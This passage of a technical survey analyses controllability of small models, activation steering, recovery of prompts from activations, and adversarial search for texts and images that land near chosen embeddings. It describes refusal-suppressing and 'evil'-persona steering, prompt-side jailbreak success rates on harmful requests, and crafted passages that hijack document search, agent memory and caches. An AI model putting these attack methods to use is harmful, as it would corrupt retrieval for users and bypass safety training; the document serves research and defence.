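In the formality experiment, another language model wrote the openings, which had nothing to do with formality. The software then drew a random number between 0 and 1 and requested a story with that formality. If the score missed the target, the software sent the model a fixed message stating whether the story was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured scores. Each conversation had at most five turns. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B had to write a story that was 25.65 per cent formal. Its first reply, about being tired of the weather, scored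 12.27 per cent. After the correction, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24 per cent.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale splits into ten bins of width 0.1. Two scores in the same bin are at most 0.1 apart, so one reply in a bin is enough to count the whole bin as reached.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a random request leads to a certain bin with probability at least p. Then m independent conversations all miss that bin with probability at most (1 − p)^m. If there are N bins, the probability of missing at least one bin of this kind is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, one needs

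m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The N in the maximum is there because each conversation ends in only one bin. For 10 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 527.2, so 528 conversations are enough. With at least 95 per cent confidence, they visit every bin that random requests hit at least 1 per cent of the time. (A worked example on toxicity in the paper, with 8 bins and p = 0.001, asks for 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073.)

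The bound holds for any model and any number of turns. It is also fairly tight. In a test with Gemma3-4B, it required 104 conversations when about 40 would have been enough.

### Values reachable from most openings

Since a single opening can exclude a value from the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues estimate a version with some slack, which contains the bins reachable from at least a share 1 − α of all openings. With α = 0.1, that means 90 per cent of them. To estimate this set, they sample k openings, estimate the reachable set for each, and keep only the bins that appear in all k sets. A bin reachable from less than 90 per cent of openings survives this with a probability below 0.9^k. The required number of openings is

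k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the total weight of the bins kept by mistake, and δ_C is the allowed probability of exceeding that limit. If both are 0.05 and α is 0.1, k is 57.

All 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. If each could fail with probability 5 per cent, the guaranteed probability that none fails would be only 0.95^57, or about 5 per cent. The software therefore allows each set a much smaller probability of failure. For formality, it used 204 conversations from each of 61 openings, or 12,444 conversations in total.

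The estimate excludes bins outside the controllable set, but it also excludes some that belong there. This contradicts the paper's statement that the estimate never omits a controllable value. The paper's example has four openings and four sentence lengths, with each length reachable from exactly three openings. With α = 0.25, all four lengths belong to the controllable set. But if each opening misses a different length, no length is reachable from all four openings, so the estimate is empty. With 61 openings, a value that is reachable from 99 per cent of them has only a 54 per cent chance of being included in the estimate.

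Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a milder rule, which keeps every bin that appears in at least 90 per cent of the sampled sets. This fixes the omissions, but they pair it with the strict rule's bound, which no longer applies. With 57 sampled openings, the milder rule would keep a bin reachable from 89 per cent of all openings about 39 per cent of the time.

### What three small models covered

The table shows the share of each range that three models covered within five turns, when the first request included five examples and the models used greedy decoding.

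| Property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of a string, 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd whole number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Without examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality range, and all leaned towards formal text. Other models have the same bias. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), prompts for formal text scored an average of 99.2 out of 100 across nine models, compared with 41.5 for informal text.

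For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples in a single turn gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples. The reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. In the conversations the paper prints, Qwen3-4B usually imitated the example closest to the requested formality and changed a few words at a time, but this did not always work. When asked for 96.31 per cent formality, it wrote four replies in a row that scored between 99.6 and 99.8 per cent, despite repeated corrections that its last reply was too formal. This error does not affect measured coverage, because the target and the replies fall in the same bin.

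SmolLM3-3B has a zero in the last row even though it followed requests for even and odd numbers with high accuracy. There were only two possible requests, one for each kind of number, and the estimate excludes "even" if there is a single opening from which neither request produces an even number. When the models sampled their tokens at random instead, all three covered both kinds. A news report, The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, says that SmolLM3-3B "fails completely" at this task, which confuses coverage with accuracy. This strict rule for excluding outputs probably also explains why Qwen3-4B covered only half of the string lengths even though it mostly wrote strings of the requested length.

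Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, coverage of formality, string length and word length grew with model size. As The Decoder notes, the study included no frontier models, so the percentages are poor evidence about the much larger systems most people use.

### Covering a range and following a request

A model's outputs can cover a whole range without matching what users request. Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how closely the output matches the request. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores drawn at random.

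The gap was widest for image generators asked for a certain colour saturation. FLUX-s and SDXL produced pictures across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. To get a picture with 30 per cent saturation from one of these models, a user would have to generate many pictures and measure them.

Image generators were also poor at placing an object in a given corner, and tended to put it in the centre. The counting requests had the form "White background. [N] [obj]s.", where N was at most 20 and the object was one of 80 kinds. The best model, FLUX-s, usually drew more objects when asked for more, with a correlation above 0.9, but its median error was 3.52 objects.

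Newer systems have the same weakness. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods on requests for 1 to 100 objects. Accuracy fell sharply as the number rose, and every system was weak above 50. The paper explains this with a model in which the requested objects compete for a limited number of places in the picture. If 10 objects land at random in 100 places, collisions remove about 0.4 objects on average. With 20 objects the loss is about 1.8, so doubling the request roughly quadruples the loss.

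Part of the measured error may come from the tool that counts the objects. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), the image model Qwen-Image was asked for 12 to 30 objects, and an automatic counter found the exact number in about 14 per cent of pictures. But the counter's result matched people's counts on only 55 per cent of the model's pictures and was 2.5 objects too low on average. When people counted, the number was still right in only 37 per cent of the pictures that formed a complete grid and 13 per cent of the others. Cheng and colleagues used a different automatic detector, so their 3.52 also combines the generator's mistakes with the detector's.

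### Several properties at once

Users often want to change one property of a text and leave the others alone. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking language models to rewrite texts and measuring reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read by 0.3, with no change in formality, and the model raises both by 0.2. The change in difficulty is a third smaller than requested. The change in formality is a side effect, equal to 71 per cent of the total change of 0.28, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and the rewrite. For Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the smallest side effects, the median side effect was 72 per cent of the total change.

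Models also did worse when a request went against the usual patterns of language. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and Llama-3.3-70B's error was 0.404 when it had to raise or lower difficulty and formality together, but 0.535 when it had to raise one and lower the other.

Better rewrites were possible but rare. Chang and colleagues had the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answer each request several times and kept the reply closest to the goal. The best of four replies had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single reply from GPT-4.1. Each doubling of the number of replies lowered the error by at most 0.031. Retraining worked better than sampling more replies. In a simpler version of the task with two properties, retraining cut the small model's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, while picking the best of 128 replies from the original model cut it to 0.210.

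Measuring coverage also takes many more conversations when properties are combined. Four properties with ten bins each give 10,000 combinations. Even if random requests hit every combination equally often, each would have a probability of 0.0001, and the bound would require about 122,000 conversations from every opening. Cheng and colleagues point out that properties tend to vary together, which leaves fewer combinations to visit. But a model that cannot separate two properties also produces side effects.

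### What "unreachable" means here

Cheng and colleagues call a target unreachable, at the chosen confidence, if the sampled conversations never produce it. The bound supports a weaker claim, that random requests produce the target with a probability below p, which was 0.05 in their experiments. If one request in a thousand produces a reply in a given bin, that bin has an 82 per cent chance of staying empty after 204 conversations. A service handling a million such requests would still produce about a thousand replies in that bin.

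The requests were also very uniform. In the formality experiment, they differed only in the number that the software asked for. A request for slang, or one that includes chat messages to imitate, falls outside this distribution, and the paper states that its guarantees do not transfer to other distributions of requests. Its own experiments include a result that did not transfer. Gemma3-4B left part of the formality range empty when the requests contained no examples, but covered all of it, with the same weights, when they contained five.

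In their account of this experiment, Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the region that Gemma3-4B missed without examples as provably unreachable by any admissible sequence of interventions. But they count examples in the prompt as admissible interventions, so the claim is false by their own definition. They also recommend such certificates to regulators because, they say, a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". In fact, a certificate covers only the distribution that the auditor sampled, although the formula gives the right sample size for any distribution.

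A low probability may be all that matters to a company that wants to know whether its customers will get what they ask for, but an attacker chooses requests because they have unusual effects. Bhargava and colleagues found prompts that would almost never appear in a random sample of ordinary requests, and some of these made a very unlikely token the most likely one.

Sampling more does not remove this difficulty. Cheng and colleagues suggest limiting the number of samples needed by using only two bins, safe and unsafe. The bound then requires about 3.7 million conversations from a single opening to find, with 95 per cent confidence, an unsafe reply that one request in a million produces. Even if none of those conversations gave an unsafe reply, an attacker could still find a request that does, because that request may have negligible probability under the auditor's distribution or lie outside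 it altogether.

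## Which points in embedding space can real inputs reach?

A network computes many intermediate vectors between its input and its final output, and we can ask which values of these vectors an input can produce. This matters when researchers change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, because it is not obvious that a prompt could produce the same activations. It also matters for search systems that measure relevance by comparing the embeddings of texts and images, because they can rank an unrelated input highly if its embedding is close to a chosen one.

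### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering adds a vector v to the activations at one layer, usually at every position, while the model runs. To compute v, researchers often take two sets of prompts, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. They average the last token's activation over each set and subtract one average from the other. A single such vector can switch a chat model's refusals on or off. Other vectors change the model's character, and in one test by Mishra and colleagues, a steered model asked for career advice recommended sabotage.

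Almost surely, no prompt given to the unaltered model would produce the steered activations. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about prompts and activations.

### Different prompts, different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had already proved that transformers with random weights are one-to-one on text, and the new theorem also covers trained transformers.

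The proof treats the weights as the variable. For two different prompts, let h(w) be the squared distance between their last activations when the model has weights w. The prompts collide exactly when h(w) = 0. If the network's nonlinearity is smooth, like GeLU, then h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, (w − 1)² is zero only at w = 1. By contrast, ReLU(w), which is not analytic, is zero for every negative w.

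The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts end in different tokens, it is enough to switch off all the layers and give these tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy a differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the set of weights that give the same activations for at least one pair still has zero volume.

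Training could in principle move the weights into this exceptional set. With the loss w²/2 and a step size of 1, for example, a single gradient step sends every starting weight to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that this does not happen to transformers with step sizes between 0 and 1, because a step can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume. Their theorem covers gradient descent on the whole data set or on batches, but most developers use adaptive variants such as Adam.

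They also looked for collisions in existing models by comparing the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They then took ten prompts with very similar activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again with no collisions. Different activations can still be close together. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in the last.

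### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

If no two prompts share an activation, one can recover a prompt from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt. An activation depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it, so SipIt can recover the prompt one token at a time. It runs the model on candidate tokens until the activation at the first position matches the observed one, then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position.

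Recovering a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 this way takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10^94 such prompts. SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, because it used gradients to choose which candidates to try first. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

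The algorithm still finds the right token from a noisy activation if the error is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' activations. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position, but with these it can recover the whole prompt, so storing a model's activations in effect stores the user's text. In theory the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

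### Why steered activations match no prompt

The set of activations that prompts can produce has zero volume, so adding a random vector to one of them almost surely gives an activation that no prompt can produce. But steering vectors are averages of the model's own activations, not random vectors, so one might suspect that adding one to a prompt's activation gives another prompt's activation.

Mishra and colleagues rule this out by adapting the proof that prompts do not collide. For two prompts and weights w, let g(w) be the squared distance between the steered activation of the first prompt and the ordinary activation of the second. For a fixed set of example prompts, the steering vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, and so is g. They construct weights for which g is not zero, so g is zero only on a set of weights with zero volume.

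The construction assumes that the example prompts vary in length and that no position has the same token in every prompt. Chat templates break the second condition by putting the same marker tokens at the start of every prompt. This is probably harmless, since shared tokens tend to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

Someone could also choose v to force a match. If one prompt's activation is a and another's is b, adding v = b − a to the first gives the second. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely breaks at the next position, where the same v is added but the two prompts' activations differ by a different vector.

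Tests of the theory used three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that adds an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. From steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When SipIt was forced to pick the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model answered that prompt in its usual way.

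SipIt's failure at the first token rules out any prompt that matches the steered activations position by position from the start. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so Llama-3.2-1B can produce only about 128,000 different activations there, and SipIt can check them all. A longer prompt might still produce similar activations at later positions.

To look for such prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 example questions and answers before the request. In Llama-3.2-1B, adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones, and the closest match came with no examples. In the other two models, the distance stayed roughly the same or grew slightly. They tried only a few kinds of prompt and say their results don't rule out others.

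### Close activations and similar behaviour

The theorem is about exact matches. A set of zero volume can still come arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the number line.

Exact equality is also too strict for real hardware. When software processes several prompts in a batch, rounding can change the activations slightly, so one prompt may not produce exactly the same activation twice. Mishra and colleagues ran into this in their batched tests, where they counted a token as a match if its activation was roughly ten times closer than the next best. If a rounding error can move an activation off the set that prompts reach without changing the reply, then we can infer little about behaviour from an activation being off that set.

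Counting prompts gives a rough idea of how close their activations could get to any given point. Suppose the activations of all 20-token prompts formed a regular grid in a cube with 2,048 dimensions. The 10^94 prompts would give only about 1.1 grid points along each axis, so most of the cube would be far from any prompt's activation. With 1,000-token prompts, there would be about 200 grid points along each axis, and every point in the cube would be within about 0.25 per cent of the cube's width, along every axis, of some prompt's activation.

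Real activations do not form a grid, and they may be concentrated in a small part of the space. So the count shows there are enough long prompts to come close to a steered activation, but not that any of them does. The SipIt tests used requests about a sentence long, for which close matches are least likely. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches open.

Even if no prompt produces activations close to the steered ones, a prompt may still cause the same behaviour. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, although its activations were further from the steered ones than without the examples. In another test, the prompt included a steered reply and the model copied it word for word, again with different activations. The paper's theorem supports only its claim about activations, and these results contradict its broader statement that no real prompt elicits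 the steered behaviour.

A model's vulnerability to steering can still differ from its vulnerability to prompts. Mishra and colleagues compared a steering attack with a simple prompt-based attack on 572 harmful requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals, which is a crude measure.

| Model | No attack | Prompt-side attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
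| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained to resist internal attacks | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

An auditor who tested only steering on the second model would have greatly overestimated what this prompt-side attack can do, although the attack's failure does not show that every prompt would fail. In the other six models tested, including the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the prompt-side attack succeeded on at least 77 per cent of requests and steering on at least 98 per cent. So the success of steering does not prove that a prompt would work, but in this small sample the prompt-side attack usually worked when steering did.

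### Encoders and the narrow cone

An encoder is a network that turns a whole text, image or sound into a single vector, with similar vectors for inputs of similar meaning. A search system stores the vectors of its documents and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to that of the user's query, so an input only has to land near a target vector to match it. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) describes attacks on three types of system that match vectors this way: document collections, the long-term memories of AI agents, and caches that reuse an old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one.

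For most encoders, the closeness of two embeddings is measured by cosine similarity, the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

Some text encoders produce similar vectors even for unrelated natural inputs. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared the vectors of search queries with those of unrelated toxic statements. The average similarity was 0.685 for E5, which means that its vectors lie in a narrow cone, but only 0.016 for MiniLM.

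We can estimate the width of the cone from these numbers. If many vectors have an average similarity of c with one another, their average similarity with their common centre is √c. For c = 0.685 this is about 0.83, or an angle of 34 degrees from the centre. In 768 dimensions, a cone of this width contains less than one part in 10^190 of all directions.

Encoders that handle several kinds of input have a separate cone for each. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from ImageBind, which encodes text, images and sound. The average similarity was 0.219 between texts and 0.292 between images, but only 0.014 between an image and a text, so the two cones are almost perpendicular. An image and its own caption had an average similarity of only 0.311.

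### Images that land among texts

Natural inputs land in the cone, but other inputs can land outside it. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, paired images with random text labels and used gradients to change the pixels until each image's vector approached that of its label. They limited how much each colour value could change, as a fraction of its range. With a limit of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the average similarity between image and label vectors in ImageBind rose to 0.57. With 16/255, a common limit in such studies, it reached 0.96.

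When an image's vector nearly coincides with a text's vector, it lies outside the cone of vectors that natural images produce. The gap between the image and text cones therefore comes from the inputs people normally use, and the network can map an image to a vector on the text side.

Some kinds of input did not get this close. The table shows the average similarity of true pairs and the highest average that optimised inputs reached, with the largest changes tested.

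| Encoder and input | True pairs | Optimised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, images | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| ImageBind, sounds | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| ImageBind, thermal images | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| AudioCLIP, images | 0.14 | 0.81 |

In the encoder AudioCLIP, the similarity between the changed sounds and the texts was 0.34 with a small limit on the change, and only 0.41 with a limit 100 times as large. Perhaps no sound gets much closer to those texts, or perhaps the search got stuck; these results aren't enough to tell which.

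An attacker may not need to get very close to the target, because a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest label only requires the chosen label to be nearer than the others. In a test without access to ImageBind's gradients, the optimised images had an average similarity of 0.26 with their targets, slightly less than true pairs have, and the classifier still chose the target label for 98 per cent of them. Amazon's commercial Titan encoder, whose internals are secret, was harder to fool. Without further changes, 3 per cent of the images optimised on open encoders fooled it, and refining them with repeated queries to Titan raised the share to 42 per cent. Generating a new picture from an ImageBind vector needed a closer match than classification did. It mostly failed at a similarity of 0.26, and at 0.37 it produced the intended kind of picture 38 per cent of the time.

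### Texts near a chosen vector

Text cannot change gradually as pixel values can, so the vectors of texts are isolated points. But there are so many texts that some have vectors close to a given target. Ben-Tov and Sharif took a toxic statement and searched for 100 tokens to append to it that would bring the resulting passage's vector close to that of an unrelated query. They did this for 50 queries and nine encoders, and in every case the passage ranked first for its query in a collection of 8.8 million passages.

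For the five encoders that use cosine similarity, the passages reached average similarities between 0.83 and 0.97. With MiniLM, the similarity rose from 0.016 to 0.974, which reduced the angle from about 89 degrees to about 13 degrees.

The other four encoders use the plain inner product, which also grows with a vector's length. Normalising the vectors would prevent an attacker from exploiting this, but these encoders don't, and the search found passages that produce long vectors. In Contriever, one of the four, the crafted passages scored about 3.5 with their queries, while passages that simply repeated the query scored about 1.4.

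A text's embedding can be close to a query's even if the text is meaningless. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) started from 256 characters of repeated colons and spaces and changed one character at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the similarity to a query. The search used no gradients and rejected any string containing a query word of three or more letters. The results look like random punctuation and letters. Gupta compared each string's similarity to the query with that of the best passage human judges had marked as relevant.

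Across seven data sets and five encoders, the optimised strings had a higher average similarity than the relevant passages in 32 of 35 combinations. With E5 on a set of scientific claims, for example, the strings averaged 0.902 and the passages 0.836. All three exceptions came from ArguAna, a data set of arguments and counterarguments, where the strings beat the best passage for only 19 per cent of queries with the encoder BGE-M3. Unoptimised random strings almost never beat the passages.

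The strings rarely worked on an encoder other than the one they were optimised for, so they seem to depend on the details of a particular network. They also did worse against ColBERTv2, where relevant passages had higher average scores than the strings on five of the seven data sets. ColBERTv2 stores a vector for each token of a passage and compares these with the tokens of the query, so a string has to match many vectors at once instead of one.

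Each target in these experiments was the vector of a real query, so the query itself was already known to produce it exactly. The experiments show that quite different texts can also produce vectors close to the target, but they do not show that texts can reach every direction. None of these studies tried a random direction far outside the cone, which would be a harder target.

### One vector close to many queries

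The centre of a group of queries is a somewhat harder target, because no text or image is known to produce it. It is also more useful to an attacker, because one input embedded near the centre can be close to many queries.

In ImageBind, the predicted average similarity between text queries and their centre is √0.219, or about 0.47, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured 0.454. This is higher than the average of 0.311 between images and their own captions, so an image at the centre would outrank most correct answers. By changing pixels within the 16/255 limit, they produced images with an average similarity of 0.392 to the queries. They estimated the centre from only 100 queries, but one such image ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, compared with 102 for the most frequently retrieved ordinary image.

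The attack was weaker when the queries were also images. In ImageBind, the optimised image ranked first for 5.5 per cent of these queries, though it was among the top ten for 88 per cent. Images are fairly similar to one another, so a correct answer is harder to outrank.

The width of the cone helps explain which text encoders are vulnerable. By the square-root rule, a passage at the centre of E5's cone would have a similarity of about 0.83 with an average query, which is close to the averages of 0.81 to 0.85 for Gupta's best relevant passages. In MiniLM, the similarity would be only about 0.13. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders with narrower cones tended to be easier to attack, but they compared too few encoders to establish a cause.

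They also built passages for queries about a single topic, such as Harry Potter. They divided sample queries into ten groups and aimed one passage at the centre of each. For six of the nine encoders, at least one of the ten passages appeared in the top ten results for more than half of the topic's other queries, on average over eight topics. To measure how well a perfect search could do, they placed artificial vectors exactly at the centres. For every encoder, the real passages achieved most of the success of the artificial vectors, so texts could get close enough to these centres for most practical purposes.

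Queries on all subjects are much more spread out. Even with 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 per cent of such queries with most encoders. An attack using the ideal vectors also needed many more passages to do much better, so the limit came mainly from the spread of the queries rather than from a shortage of suitable texts.

Attacks of this kind do not require access to the encoder's weights. *TROPT* (2026) describes passages optimised so that their embeddings approach the average vector of a set of queries. Some were optimised for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which outsiders can use only through its public interface.

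An input near a general centre resembles too many queries, and defences can exploit this. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested a defence that lowers the score of any item that matches an unusual number of typical queries. It reduced the share of queries for which their general-purpose image ranked first from 85 per cent to zero. The defence had little effect on images aimed at a small cluster of related queries, because they resemble few typical queries. These images ranked first for all queries in their cluster without the defence and for 95 per cent with it.

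## How do searches find an input for a chosen output?

A search needs a measure of how far an attempt is from success, called the loss. If the target is a vector y, a common loss is the squared distance |f(x) − y|², which is zero exactly when x is a pre-image of y. If the target is a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the usual loss is

−log p(t₁) − log p(t₂) − … − log p(tₙ)

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to tᵢ, given the input and the earlier target tokens. The loss is 0 if the model gives every target token a probability of 1, and it grows by about 0.69 each time the probability of the whole target text halves.

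The search then looks for an input that makes the loss small and stays within set limits, such as a range of pixel values or a maximum number of tokens. To find one inserted text that works in several contexts, an experimenter can add up the losses from each context, as *TROPT* does in its general statement of the problem.

### Following the gradient

With white-box access, the main tool is gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each entry of the input, and each step moves the input a little way against it:

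new x = x − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. Training a network works the same way, except that it changes the weights instead of the input. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all input entries. It takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, whether the input has ten entries or a million.

If x must stay within limits, the software can move it back to the nearest permitted point after every step, which is called projection. For a picture whose pixel values may change by at most 16/255, projection cuts every larger change back to 16/255. If f(x) = x + tanh(x), the target is 1, and x must stay within 0.1 of zero, then the pre-image near 0.52 is not permitted. Gradient descent pushes x up to 0.1 and projection keeps it there, where the output is about 0.2.

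Another option is to describe the inputs so that every candidate stays within the limit. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) searches for the starting noise of image generators, where noise vectors of unusual length tend to give poor pictures. One version of the search only rotates a random noise vector, which keeps its length the same.

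Gradient descent can stall even when a permitted pre-image exists. The surjective layer g(x) = x − 4x/√(x² + 1) produces the output 3 from an input near 6.96. If the search starts at 0, where the slope of g is −3, it moves left because decreasing x raises the output. At x ≈ −1.23 it reaches a local maximum, where the output is 1.87. A small step in either direction would lower the output, so the search stops. A search that starts at 2 moves right and finds the solution, which is why researchers often try several starting points.

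Flat regions cause a different kind of failure. The function ReLU(x − 5) is zero for every x below 5, so its gradient there is also zero and does not indicate that raising x above 5 would increase the output.

### Strong and weak directions

Some outputs are hard to reach because the network responds only weakly to the inputs that lead to them. Consider the linear map

f(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 0.01x₂)

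The factors 10 and 0.01 are the map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The output (1, 0) has the pre-image (0.1, 0). The output (0, 1) is just as long, but its pre-image is (0, 100), which is 1,000 times as long. If the input may have a length of at most 1, the output's second coordinate can't exceed 0.01.

Gradient descent is also very slow in the weak direction. If the loss is half the squared distance, the search becomes unstable in the strong direction when the step size η is above 0.02. With η = 0.01, the first entry is right after one step. The error in the second output shrinks by one part in a million per step, so halving it takes about 693,000 steps. After 200 steps, the second output has reached 0.0002, while its target is 1.

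Adaptive methods such as Adam rescale the step for each entry according to the size of recent gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam would move the second entry by about 0.1 per step and cover the distance in about 1,000 steps. Rescaling entries separately works well here because the weak direction lies along a single entry, but it helps much less when that direction runs diagonally across many entries.

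For small changes in the input, trained networks behave approximately like linear maps, often with very unequal singular values. Jiang and Haghtalab expect training to produce these nearly low-rank matrices, which can make a search slow even when the network is surjective.

### Finding inputs for GPT-2 one vector at a time

In their GPT-2 experiment, Jiang and Haghtalab used 20 sentences from New York Times articles, with 7 to 37 words each, and 25 strings of random words, with lengths of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50. Because no output depends on later inputs, they could search one position at a time:

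1. Set the first input vector to zero, and use gradient descent to bring the first output vector close to the target vector for the first token.
2. Keep the first input vector fixed, and find the second one in the same way.
3. Continue until every position has an input vector.

The search took 200 steps per vector, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a vector has 768 entries, so the search adjusts 768 numbers at a time, whereas a joint search over 50 positions would adjust 38,400. On an A100 graphics processor, the search took about 10.25 seconds per token, or about eight and a half minutes for 50 tokens. The search succeeded for all 45 targets.

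The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed. If it fails, Jiang and Haghtalab suggest working backwards through the blocks and searching for the input of each block in turn. This fallback turned out to be unnecessary for GPT-2.

GPT-2 was also a fairly easy case. One input vector holds about 12,000 bits if each entry is a 16-bit number, while choosing one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens takes only about 16 bits. The output vector can also fall anywhere in the region where the chosen token scores highest.

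Success depends on being able to choose every input vector freely. A text prompt allows only about 50,000 tokens at each position. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, there may be no token that gives the desired output, in which case fixing one position at a time fails.

### One input vector for a whole text

Jiang and Haghtalab supplied a new vector for every output token, so GPT-2 never had to continue a text by itself. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They put one free vector before a text and used gradient descent to find a value for it that makes the model predict the whole text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from books and up to 792 tokens of random words.

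They counted a text as recovered if the model predicted at least 99 per cent of its tokens when given the correct previous tokens at every position. In ordinary use the model reads its own previous tokens, so one early mistake can make the later tokens wrong too. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often. In three Llama models, vectors that gave about 99 per cent accuracy with the correct previous tokens reproduced less than 1 per cent of the text when the model read its own. Nearly all the mistakes were in the first two tokens. The loss gives these tokens no extra weight, although all the later tokens depend on them.

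Even a tiny error rate can matter. When the model was given the correct previous tokens for the texts of 1,568 tokens, its accuracy averaged 99.96 per cent, or less than one mistake per text. When the model wrote by itself, its accuracy fell to 40 per cent.

Tarasov and colleagues avoid this by lengthening the target gradually. Their search first finds a vector that makes the model write the first token, then adjusts that vector until the model writes the first two, and so on. It stops when it can no longer get every token right within a fixed number of steps. From these vectors, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens on its own without a mistake. As the text grew longer, the region of suitable vectors around the current solution shrank, which made the next token harder to add.

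At least part of this length limit came from the search, not the model. In a variant, Tarasov and colleagues wrote the input vector as Wz + b, where z has only 256 entries, and adjusted W, z and b together. Because b can be any vector, this changes the path of the search but not the set of possible inputs. Yet the average length rose from 1,438 to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 335 to 957 for the smaller model SmolLM2-1.7B.

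The searches also found very different inputs for the same text. From the same starting point, different learning rates led to equally good vectors that were far apart and almost perpendicular. But W and b fitted to one set of texts were of little use for another. When Tarasov and colleagues fitted them to 50 texts with SmolLM2-1.7B and then kept them fixed for 50 new texts, the average length fell from 742 tokens to 9.

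*On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes a search over two free vectors, one in the first position and the other repeated in all remaining positions. The model produces the whole text in a single pass, so early mistakes cannot spread. The search stops when it has recovered a set share of the tokens, such as 90 per cent.

### Choosing among tokens

Gradient descent cannot change a token slightly, because there is no token between "cat" and "dog". But the gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. If another token has the embedding e′, swapping it in changes the loss by approximately

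g · (e′ − e)

One backward pass gives g for every position, and scoring each possible swap then takes only an inner product. A prompt of 10 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 500,000 possible swaps, and running the model on each would take far longer.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and embeddings of different tokens are usually not close together. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token has e = 0. The loss is 1 and its slope is −2. The estimated loss is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for a token at 0.9 and 1 − 6 = −5 for a token at 3. The token at 3 has the lower estimate, but its real loss is 4, while the real loss of the token at 0.9 is 0.01.

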